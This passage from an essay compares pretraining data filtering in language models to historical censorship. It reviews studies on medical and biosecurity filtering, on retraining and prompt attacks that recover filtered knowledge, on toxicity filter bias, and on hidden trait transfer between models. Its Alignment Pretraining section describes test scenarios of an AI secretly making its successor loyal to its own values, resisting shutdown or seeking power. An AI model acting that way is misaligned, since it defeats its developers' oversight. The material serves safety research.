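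Chen and colleagues suggest that the test documents were a poor guide to real web pages because language models had written them. They also suspect that harm is easier to convey through examples than through rules. Domenico Gerosolomitano similarly warned that his twenty rules for censors took much study to apply.

### Hiding single tokens

Rathi and Radford compared filtering documents with filtering tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and tried to keep out medicine. They filtered tokens in two ways: loss masking, which leaves a medical word in place as context, and replacement with a "hidden" token. Replacement is the closest thing in AI training to a black bar, and it is even closer to the crosses in prewar Japanese magazines, because each missing token gets its own mark.

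Suppose a 1,000-token article about a football club spends 30 tokens on a player's knee operation. The four possible treatments work out as follows:

| Treatment | Medical tokens the model trains to predict | Medical tokens it receives as context | Other tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter keeps the article | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Document filter removes the article | 0 | 0 | 970 |
| Loss masking | 0 | 30 | 0 |
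| Replacement with hidden tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the whole article also removes about 32 harmless tokens for each medical one. Keeping it leaves in all 30 medical tokens, and a document filter would probably keep it, since it is plainly about football. The perfect results for the two token methods in the table depend on every token being labelled correctly. A classifier that found 90 percent of the medical tokens and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would remove 27 medical tokens, miss 3 and remove about 10 harmless ones.

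Many documents mix medical and non-medical text. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, only about 23 percent of documents contained no medical tokens, while 37 percent were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore discarded much non-medical text and still left scattered medical passages in the corpus.

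Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. The word "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing, and "insert the" is medical only if "catheter" follows. Rathi and Radford first used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and they picked out about 600 that respond to medical text. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It combines a model that processes the text forwards with one that processes it backwards, so it can use the words on both sides of a token.

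Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest model trained with hidden tokens, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing they had used. With document filtering, it would need about one thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30 because it seems to depend on extending a trend line past the smallest model the researchers trained. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so the computing needed grew roughly with the square of the size, and the smallest model took about 1/900 as much as the largest. A factor of 7,000 falls well outside that range, while 30 falls within it. Token filtering clearly had a much larger effect on medical text, but the exact ratio between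 the two methods is uncertain.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the models scored near chance after either kind of filtering, and scores at chance can't show which method removed more knowledge. The token-filtered models still did somewhat worse than the document-filtered one on one of those sets and on a third test. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, but neither method affected scores in subjects further from medicine.

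### Fluent but false answers

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to chat, asked them health questions that people often type into search engines, and had another language model judge the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness much more than coherence and relevance. According to the paper's main text, answers were about 4 times less coherent and relevant and 10 times less correct, while the figure caption gives 3 times for coherence and relevance and up to 20 times for correctness.

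Some of the answers are gibberish, but others are fluent and wrong. Asked how adults get botulism, a severe form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking listed "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with hidden tokens described a cold as "a lack of heat" and gave temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The filter had presumably removed "cold" where it meant an illness and kept it where it meant the weather, so the model used the meaning that remained.

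So removing text from a corpus can have the same effect as replacing it. Although the developer wrote nothing false, the user gets a confident wrong answer and no sign that anything was removed. That is acceptable if the question is how to make a weapon. It is much worse if the filter also removed ordinary health advice and the person asking is ill.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to plant falsehoods in language models and largely failed. They had a language model rewrite thousands of papers on dangerous biology in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways a non-expert would not notice, and the other inserted misplaced school-level facts about cells. They mixed the false papers into the last stage of training. By one measure, the models became slightly slower to relearn the subject. On most tests, though, adding false papers worked no better than filtering alone,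 and it often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology.

The researchers had not expected this. They suspect that even false papers familiarised the models with the subject, which helped the models guess on multiple-choice tests. They also point out that the rewriting model changed each paper separately, so the falsehoods did not form a consistent belief. The Basel censors did not have this problem, because printers repeated the same altered line for centuries and nothing in the new editions contradicted it.

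### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer would usually prefer a model that declines a dangerous question to one that invents an answer. Presumably, a model must know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Experiments on filtering out toxic language give this idea some support.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence and to answer other requests normally. They then tried new questions of both kinds:

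- The model with hidden tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and showed no notable increase in refusing other requests.
- The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model and also left other requests alone.
- The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Their explanation is that the model only needs to distinguish material it has trained on from material it has not, which doesn't require understanding medicine. When every medical word in the corpus is hidden, a question full of medical words looks unlike anything in the training text, and the model can learn to refuse such unfamiliar text. Toxic language is different because the same words also appear in harmless sentences. The explanation may also account for the document-filtered model's trouble, since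 so many medical words survived in articles about other subjects that medical questions were harder to distinguish from the training text.

If a filtered model only separates the familiar from the unfamiliar, it should struggle to tell two unfamiliar subjects apart. Rathi and Radford tested this by using the internal activity of small models to sort text. Filtered models separated medicine from everything else about as well as the unfiltered one did, but they were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer therefore could not easily train such a model to discuss the common cold but refuse questions about brain surgery.

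This is good evidence for the explanation, though all of it comes from small models. The result for document filtering also depends partly on how the model refuses. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused fewer ordinary requests. Hidden tokens had an advantage with both forms of refusal.

In this experiment, marks in the training text that users never see made it easier to produce a refusal, which they do see.

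### Retraining

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the text its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues did this to their own models, using 24,453 papers on dangerous biology. Two passes through the papers came to about 305 million tokens and took 17 hours on two chips. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models whose only protection came from post-training.

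The researchers also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, apparently because those models had little hidden knowledge to recover. But retraining on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles how a model processes a forbidden subject. Articles on unrelated subjects could not have taught the circuit-broken models about biological weapons, so the knowledge must have been in them all along.

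Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needs before it predicts such text as well as the unfiltered model does. At 1.8 billion weights, a model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much medical text as one that had gone through unlearning (rounded down to 10 in the paper's introduction). Loss masking required 3 times as much as unlearning, and document filtering 1.5 times. With every method, larger models recovered after retraining equal to a smaller share of their original training. Filtering also lost some of its protection as models grew, but more slowly than unlearning did.

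Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion weights and got less reassuring numbers. They retrained each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model that had no extra training. These are the results for the largest models:

| How the researchers kept medicine out | Tokens of medical papers needed to catch up |
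|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 |
| Hidden tokens | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with active suppression | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, while the original training used some 20 billion. Active suppression interrupts normal training every fifty steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The developer therefore has to keep the removed documents, just as a censor needed the original text to know what to cut.

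The replication supports the finding that hiding tokens has a longer-lasting effect than filtering documents, but gives less support to the finding that it spares neighbouring subjects. In the largest models, hiding tokens did more than twice as much damage to medical knowledge as filtering documents, but also more than twice as much to biology. This does not directly contradict the earlier finding, because the researchers had not matched the two methods for medical damage.

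Much of the difference between a novel's worth of text and the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood probably comes from what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can improve at this by picking up their style and vocabulary before it has learned many facts. O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers to factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi also let the attacker choose the most effective training settings for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate for their main attack. The subjects, model sizes and amounts of training differed too.

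Researchers also dispute the reason for the resistance. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) report short retraining runs on the Deep Ignorance models in which the filtered model's advantage could vanish or even reverse without any change in what either model had learned. They therefore doubt that the missing information explains the advantage. The ranking of filtering above unlearning has better support than any particular number of steps or tokens, but it also depends on the unlearning method and attack that researchers choose.

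O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not a lot, since someone who can run a hundred can usually run thousands. They think getting the text is harder. The WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they are harmless stand-ins that experts were free to write. An attacker would have to find or produce dangerous material. No one knows how much they would need or how good it would have to be.

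### Text supplied in the prompt

People can also give a filtered model the missing text in a prompt, without retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 summaries of papers on dangerous biology and had a language model write a question about each. They asked each question twice, once on its own and once with the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary.

The researchers had designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the summary. The experiment therefore shows that a filtered model can find and use a fact in an unfamiliar text, but not that it can plan a difficult project from many papers, which would take background knowledge that no single summary provides.

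Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous text in the prompt but offered little protection against retraining. Combining the two protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the summary, none of the defences worked.

A filtered model is like a copy of the Basel Talmud, whose printer never set the original words in type, so readers could not recover them by washing off ink. Removing knowledge before a model learns it likewise holds up better than inking out passages did, as long as the model cannot work out what is missing from the rest of its corpus. Filtering has to start early, though, because Rathi and Radford found that starting 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

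But an uncut copy is now much easier to get. Readers of the Basel edition waited about three centuries for a collation, while a model with a search tool can fetch a missing paper in seconds. Filtering the training corpus doesn't affect what the search tool finds, so it protects better against dangerous text that is rare or secret than against text anyone can look up.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who could find the text through a model's search tool could also find it without the model, so the model adds little. That is true of a fact anyone can understand by reading it, but less convincing for a technical paper the person cannot follow, because explaining difficult texts is one of the main uses of these models. Rathi and Radford offer another reason for optimism. An advanced model that lacks background knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, and its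 written reasoning would give monitoring software more to detect.

Developers can also make use of the second copy. Rathi and Radford imagine a company that offers a filtered model to the public and a complete one to approved users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving approved users access to a database of the missing papers instead. Italian doctors similarly applied for permission to keep Leonhart Fuchs's botanical books. Restricting access to a model in this way works only while the company controls the complete version, so it stops working once someone publishes that version's weights.

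### Stand-in subjects, small models and imperfect labels

The published experiments mostly remove stand-ins for the knowledge that worries developers. One stand-in is medicine, a huge subject with its own vocabulary, which makes it relatively easy for a classifier to recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A few dangerous techniques within an otherwise harmless science might be harder to isolate, because the text around them would be about ordinary laboratory work.

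Some developers already filter training data to guard against real dangers. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The makers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, left out many viral proteins. Filtering a sequence database is presumably easier than filtering the web, since its entries are already labelled.

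A larger uncertainty is whether filtering would work as well on bigger or more capable models. Even the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was weak. It answered 43 percent of the harder multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 65 percent for Llama 3.1, a public model of similar size trained on far more text. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats whether more capable models need more thorough filtering as an open question.

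The same paper cites a 2025 study that found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI's documentation for the model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), says the company filtered its training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". A filter can therefore fail in a widely used model even if it works in a laboratory one, though a single case doesn't show whether the cause was the model's size, the filter or something else.

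When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove anything doubtful can compensate, because a large model can still learn harmless subjects from what remains, but it makes the model somewhat worse at everything. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens, and those labels also contained mistakes.

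The labels in these experiments also came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. The Church could ask converts from Judaism to read difficult Hebrew, but a company training the world's most capable model has no more capable model to label its data. Even perfect labels would only identify text about a subject, and some of the text that most improves a model's ability in that subject may not mention it.

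Larger public experiments could settle some of this, but few groups can afford them. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the big companies have the money for such work but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Those companies are also the only ones who could compare a leading model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data.

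## What filtering does to the rest of a model

A filtered model can score well on average and still be badly damaged in particular areas. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models kept their scores on general tests, but such tests would not show whether a model had lost the ability to handle one community's English or recognise an insult. A student of the Basel Talmud could likewise have passed an exam on the laws of the Sabbath despite the edition's cuts. Researchers have looked for such side effects mostly in filters for offensive language, which developers have used longer than filters for dangerous science.

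### Harmless text that filters discard

The best-documented case is C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They deleted every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting such words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without this step.

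The blocklist removed about 8 percent of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21 percent of the tokens. The average discarded page was therefore about 1,400 tokens long, while the average surviving page had about 430. Because a single listed word was enough to remove a page, long pages were much more likely to be removed than short ones.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

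They also used a statistical model built from tweets and census data to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English. Words for sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than words for other identities. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and found that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

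The blocklist was not the main reason C4 has so little African American English. Pages in that dialect make up 0.07 percent of the finished corpus and would have made up about 0.11 percent without the blocklist. Most of the shortage must have arisen earlier, perhaps because of who publishes web pages, or because another filter dropped any page that software was less than 99 percent sure was English. These figures may also be off, because the model that identified dialect was built from tweets. Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists and expect models to work worse for the affected groups, but they did not test this by training models with and without the list.

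C4 is now old, and many developers have moved from word lists to classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters of both kinds on five samples of about 100,000 web pages each. They found people's names in the text, looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

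| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| C4's list of bad words | −2.3% | −1.6% | −4.2% | −3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of hateful terms | −0.4% | −0.6% | −0.5% | −0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | −0.11% | −0.11% | −0.13% | −0.11% |
| FastText, a toxicity classifier | −0.3% | −0.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
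| Profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | −0.21% | −0.22% | −0.89% | −0.52% |
| Quality: resemblance to Wikipedia | −15.1% | −17.2% | −12.7% | −11.2% |
| Quality: resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | −44.6% | −42.6% | −33.1% | −33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically make women scarcer in training data. All five of those filters do lower women's share of mentions, but the effect is small. The C4 list, for example, reduces it from 21.5 percent to 21.2 percent. The quality filters remove far more text and raise women's share, which reaches nearly 25 percent with the filter based on Reddit.

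Some of the loss is also intended. The C4 list mostly catches pornography, and the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions disappeared was "pornographic actor". Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. The Hatebase list is harder to defend, because its five most frequent matches include "married to" and "of white". Deleting a sentence because it contains "married to" is the same kind of mistake as replacing "Greek" in a sentence that recommends Greek, as a Warsaw edition of the Talmud did.

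The filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only about 36 percent of the sentences that FastText did. A developer who uses one of these tools adopts its definition of harm, probably without having examined it.

Quality filters are a poor substitute for filters that target harmful text. The filter based on Reddit removed 45 percent of all sentences but only 31 percent of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15 percent of all sentences and less than 10 percent of the harmful ones. Both raised the proportion of harmful sentences in the remaining text.

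For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights on different selections of text. Removing low-quality pages from C4 made models better at answering questions on average, but also 7 to 11 percent more likely to produce toxic text, meaning profanity, insults, threats or attacks on a group. A likely reason is that well-written text is often rude. Of all the sources they examined, books had the most profanity and sex, and also scored highly for quality.

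### Recognising an insult

Longpre and colleagues also filtered for toxicity directly. Perspective gives each page a score from 0 to 1, and they removed pages above various limits. They then gave every model the same extra training in spotting hate speech and tested how well it did. These are the changes for C4, relative to a model trained on all of it (their copy of C4 had not gone through the word list):

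| Pages removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic ones | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Any with a word on the C4 list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

A model recognises toxic text less well if it was trained on less of it, and later training does not fully correct this. The trade still looks favourable for most purposes. A company building a chatbot would surely accept a 1.8 percent loss in recognition for 35 percent less toxic output, although a company building a tool for moderating forums might not. Filtering with the classifier cut toxic output by more than filtering with the word list did, for the same loss in recognition.

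Most of the 5.2 percent loss in the last row comes from two sets of test sentences that people wrote to fool hate-speech detectors. Accuracy fell by 7 and 9 percentage points on those sets, and by no more than 2 on the other two. This makes sense if a model can learn to spot crude abuse from a few examples but needs a wide range of training text to spot subtle abuse.

The strictest filter also lowered scores on unrelated questions by 2.7 percent. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the model may simply have had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed more of C4 (54 percent) slightly raised the same scores.

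In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that training on toxic text can make the finished model less toxic. They trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They then tried to reduce each model's toxicity. One method, steering, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushes the model away from it while it writes. Another, preference training, is an ordinary form of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

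Training data that was 10 percent 4chan gave the best results. In the table, toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on a set of prompts called Toxigen. Loss is the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, and lower is better for both measures.

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
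| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Before any correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, but it was the less toxic of the two after each correction in the table. When 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data, the benefit from steering shrank but didn't disappear.

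Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. As with word embeddings, each concept can be pictured as an arrow. A model has many more concepts than dimensions, so the arrows cannot all be at right angles to one another. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest cosine, ignoring the sign, between its arrow and any other. When three arrows on a flat page are spread as evenly as possible, each has an entanglement of 0.5. For *N* arrows in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)).

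Li and colleagues tested the idea on toy models that had to store 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, where the formula gives a minimum of 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, but became less so as the researchers added more examples of them. For example, if a model trained on little abuse stores it close to bluntness, pushing the model away from abuse will also make it less blunt. More examples of abuse give the concept its own direction, which the developer can suppress with less damage to everything else.

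The steering results are less decisive than they look in the table, because strong steering does more harm to the 4chan model's general ability. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean model, which leave the two with almost the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). On Toxigen the 4chan model is still much less toxic, scoring 8.2 against 19.8. But on a second set of prompts the clean model is slightly less toxic, scoring 13.3 against 14.3. The preference training results are more convincing, because the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets with almost no extra harm to its general ability. Training the models to imitate good answers, another common kind of post-training, gave the 4chan model only a slight advantage.

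All of this assumes that somebody applies the steering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it off, and would then have the more toxic of the two models. The experiment also used small models and only two training runs for each mixture. Li and colleagues tell developers to find the right share for themselves.

Filtering out knowledge seems to affect a model differently from filtering out tone. Rathi and Radford's models with hidden tokens learned to refuse medical questions better, probably because medical words had become unfamiliar. Unfamiliar words don't help a model handle insults, because a court ruling that quotes a racist insult contains the same words as the post it condemns.

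If that is right, the useful distinction is whether a subject shares its vocabulary with harmless text. Computer security presumably does, as insults do, because instructions for defending a network and for attacking it use much the same terms. Nobody has tested the explanation by filtering one model for tone and an otherwise identical one for knowledge. The studies also measured different skills: recognising abuse, producing less of it and refusing a question.

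### Stories about misbehaving machines

Some researchers worry that a model may learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, much of which concerns machines that lie, seek power or resist being switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying how much of this text models were trained on. The models had 6.9 billion weights, and the unfiltered one started from the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*.

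To measure behaviour, they wrote thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers want. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to its own values. The researchers compared several kinds of training text:

- The filtered corpus left out pages about AI, and pages about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the main corpus.
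- Other corpora kept everything and added millions of machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts either badly or well.
- In some runs the added documents came only in a short final stage of pretraining.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action. Choosing at random would give 50 percent.

| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
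|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 15% |
| Text about AI removed, well-behaved AI added throughout | 4% | 16% |

Removing text about AI helped at first, but the advantage had shrunk from 14 points to 4 by the end of post-training. Adding examples of AI behaving well, which runs against a censor's instinct to remove text, helped much more, and most of that benefit lasted. With those examples in the training data, it made little difference whether the usual stories about bad machines were there too.

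In the rows for badly behaved AI, a model trained throughout on extra stories about misbehaving machines behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered model, and slightly better than the filtered one. Tice and colleagues point to Li and colleagues' result as a possible explanation, since a model that has learned a lot about bad behaviour may be easier to correct. But the same kind of documents had the opposite effect when they came at the end of training. Exposure to bad examples therefore doesn't reliably improve a model's behaviour, and the researchers say they don't understand why the timing matters so much.

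Filtering also had a drawback that the table does not show. On a separate personality test, before post-training, the filtered model gave more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers than the unfiltered one. Removing every account of machines behaving badly also removed most accounts of machine behaviour of any kind. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned so little about how an AI should behave that its answers drifted towards chance.

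The size of the benefit from good examples should be treated with some caution. For each of the main scenarios, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents describing an AI that made the right choice in a similar situation, so the results on those scenarios may partly reflect learned answers. But the good examples also lowered the share of misaligned choices from 40 to 6 percent on 1,503 other scenarios that had no such documents, so the model had learned more than particular answers. The scenarios only tested whether the model picked the better of two options, which is very different from behaving well over a week of unsupervised work. The researchers also did only one training run for each kind of text, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

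General ability fell a little too. Across seven tests, the average score after post-training was 49 percent for the unfiltered model, 48 for the filtered one and 45 for the one with good examples throughout.

The researchers also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal machine companion. These did far less than the documents about specific dilemmas, possibly because most of a novel is about other things.

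### Facts a model can work out

Any filtered corpus still contains clues to what the developer took out. A reader of the censored Talmud can work out which people keep every Sunday holy, and a physicist could calculate a weight of tritium from Gordon Dean's count of bombs. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can make similar inferences from clues scattered over thousands of training documents.

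In their best-known task, they gave a place a meaningless name such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from known cities. A single distance, such as 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, puts the place somewhere on a huge circle. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance shows which point is correct. City 50337 was Paris, but no document stated this. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the location, and added small errors to the distances.

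They then asked the model what country City 50337 is in, what the city is called and what people eat there. The training had included no such questions, the prompt did not contain the clues, and the model could not reason in writing before it answered. Over ten training runs with five hidden cities, it consistently gave the right answer for a city more often than it gave that same answer for the other hidden cities. It had apparently combined the distances during training and connected what it already knew about Paris to the new name.

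Other tasks involved working out how biased a coin was from single flips, or what a mathematical function did from examples of its output. The models succeeded at some of these and failed at others, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability "unreliable", particularly in smaller models and for complex patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two. Both models are now old, so their failures in 2024 don't show the limits of current models.

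GPT-3.5 did worse when the documents were in its prompt than when it was trained on them. With up to 200 of the same documents in the prompt, and still no written reasoning, it essentially failed to identify the cities. A developer who tests whether a model can infer a fact from a few documents in its prompt could therefore underestimate what the same model would learn in training.

This is the best experimental support for applying Galison's objection, that nobody can take single facts out of a connected science, to language models. But the task was easier than reconstructing a dangerous technique from filtered data, for two reasons. Each hidden city had about 5,000 clues, all plain statements about one thing, whereas clues to a dangerous technique would be sparse and mixed with everything else. More importantly, nobody had removed information about Paris from the model's original training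 data. The model had already learned the city's location, language and food, and only had to identify which known place the new name referred to. If a filter had deleted every page about Paris, the model might have inferred the city's location, but it could not have inferred what people eat there.

That distinction suggests which removals are easy to undo. Hiding the link between two things the model has learned about, such as which of several familiar chemicals a factory used, protects little if the surrounding text narrows down the answer. Removing a whole body of knowledge leaves the model much less to connect. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models fit this pattern, since they were trained on plenty of ordinary biology but apparently could not infer the dangerous kind from it. A much larger model might infer more from the same remaining text.

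Some traits can pass through a filter without leaving any sign a person could find. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded everything except plain numbers and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 percent of answers, up from 12 percent. Undesirable traits could pass between models in the same way.

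The effect depended on both models having started from the same base model. Giving the first model a preference for owls slightly changes its weights, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training a second model with the same starting weights to imitate those numbers can change its weights in a similar way, so it also develops the preference. In a model with different starting weights, training on the same numbers changes the weights in unrelated ways.

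No censor faced anything like this, because the material to be removed was never readable in the text. Collation would not help either, since these lists mean nothing different from any other lists. The problem arises only under a narrow condition. It does not affect pages written by people, and a developer can avoid it by not training a model on the output of an untrustworthy model that shares its ancestry. Shared ancestry is unlikely to explain the results in *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, because the added documents came from models with other origins. But developers often train new models on text from their own earlier ones, and filtering that text by its words alone is not enough.

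### Old distortions that nobody has measured in models

Researchers have measured one of expurgation's historical distortions very well, the careless deletion of harmless text because of a single word. They could count the losses from C4 exactly because the uncut snapshot survives, but they have mostly measured the damage to the corpus. Neither Dodge and colleagues nor Stranisci and Hardmeier trained models to see whether the missing pages changed how a model writes about women or understands African American English. The missing pages probably had some effect, given how readily Waight and colleagues changed a model's politics with a few thousand articles, but its size is unknown.

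Filtering could lead a model to credit the wrong people for discoveries, though researchers apparently have not tested this. Cuts to the Smyth Report made the atomic bomb look like the work of physicists, and cuts to the Oppenheimer transcript hid Ulam's part in the hydrogen bomb. A filter for dangerous chemistry might similarly cause a model to understate chemists' part in the history of science. Researchers could easily check by asking a filtered and an unfiltered model the same questions about who discovered what.

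Experiments on models have shown only the first half of what happened at Berakhot 3a, where a censor's sentence entered the text and later editors explained it as if a rabbi had written it. Rathi and Radford's filtered model, which blamed botulism on social media, shows that a filter can produce a fluent falsehood, but their experiment stopped after one generation of models. Printers copied the Basel wording for centuries. Models now learn from a web that contains a great deal of other models' writing, so a false answer from a filtered model could end up in the next corpus with no sign of where it came from. *Subliminal Learning* tracked a preference from one model to another, but it did not track a factual error through several models.

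## Removing content from finished models and from their answers

Developers have to filter training data before a model learns from it, but they may decide only later to remove something. For example, a publisher might complain about a novel in the corpus months after the model's release. The developer can then change the model, which is called unlearning, or leave it unchanged and check its answers. Censors faced the same problem with books that people already owned.

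### Replacing Harry Potter with generic terms

An early experiment comes closest to the substitutions in old books. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, forget J. K. Rowling's novels.

Running training in reverse, by penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the Harry Potter books, fails to make it forget them because most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If Harry introduces himself with "My name is", a penalty on "Harry" mainly teaches the model to forget how people introduce themselves. If the model learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend, it will name Hermione, another character from the books.

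Eldan and Russinovich wanted to know what a model that had never read the books would predict at each point instead. They estimated it like this:

1. GPT-4 went through passages from the books, listed names and expressions peculiar to them, and suggested a generic replacement for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon".
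2. The researchers put the replacements into the text and recorded how strongly Llama 2 expected each possible next word. Jon is more likely than Harry to study art.
3. They trained a second copy of Llama 2 on the books until it knew them even better, and marked down every word that this copy expected more strongly. If *g* is a word's score from step 2 and *r* its score from the second copy, the new score is *g* − 5 × max(0, *r* − *g*).
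4. They trained the original model on the original text, with Harry's name still in it, to predict whichever word now had the highest score.

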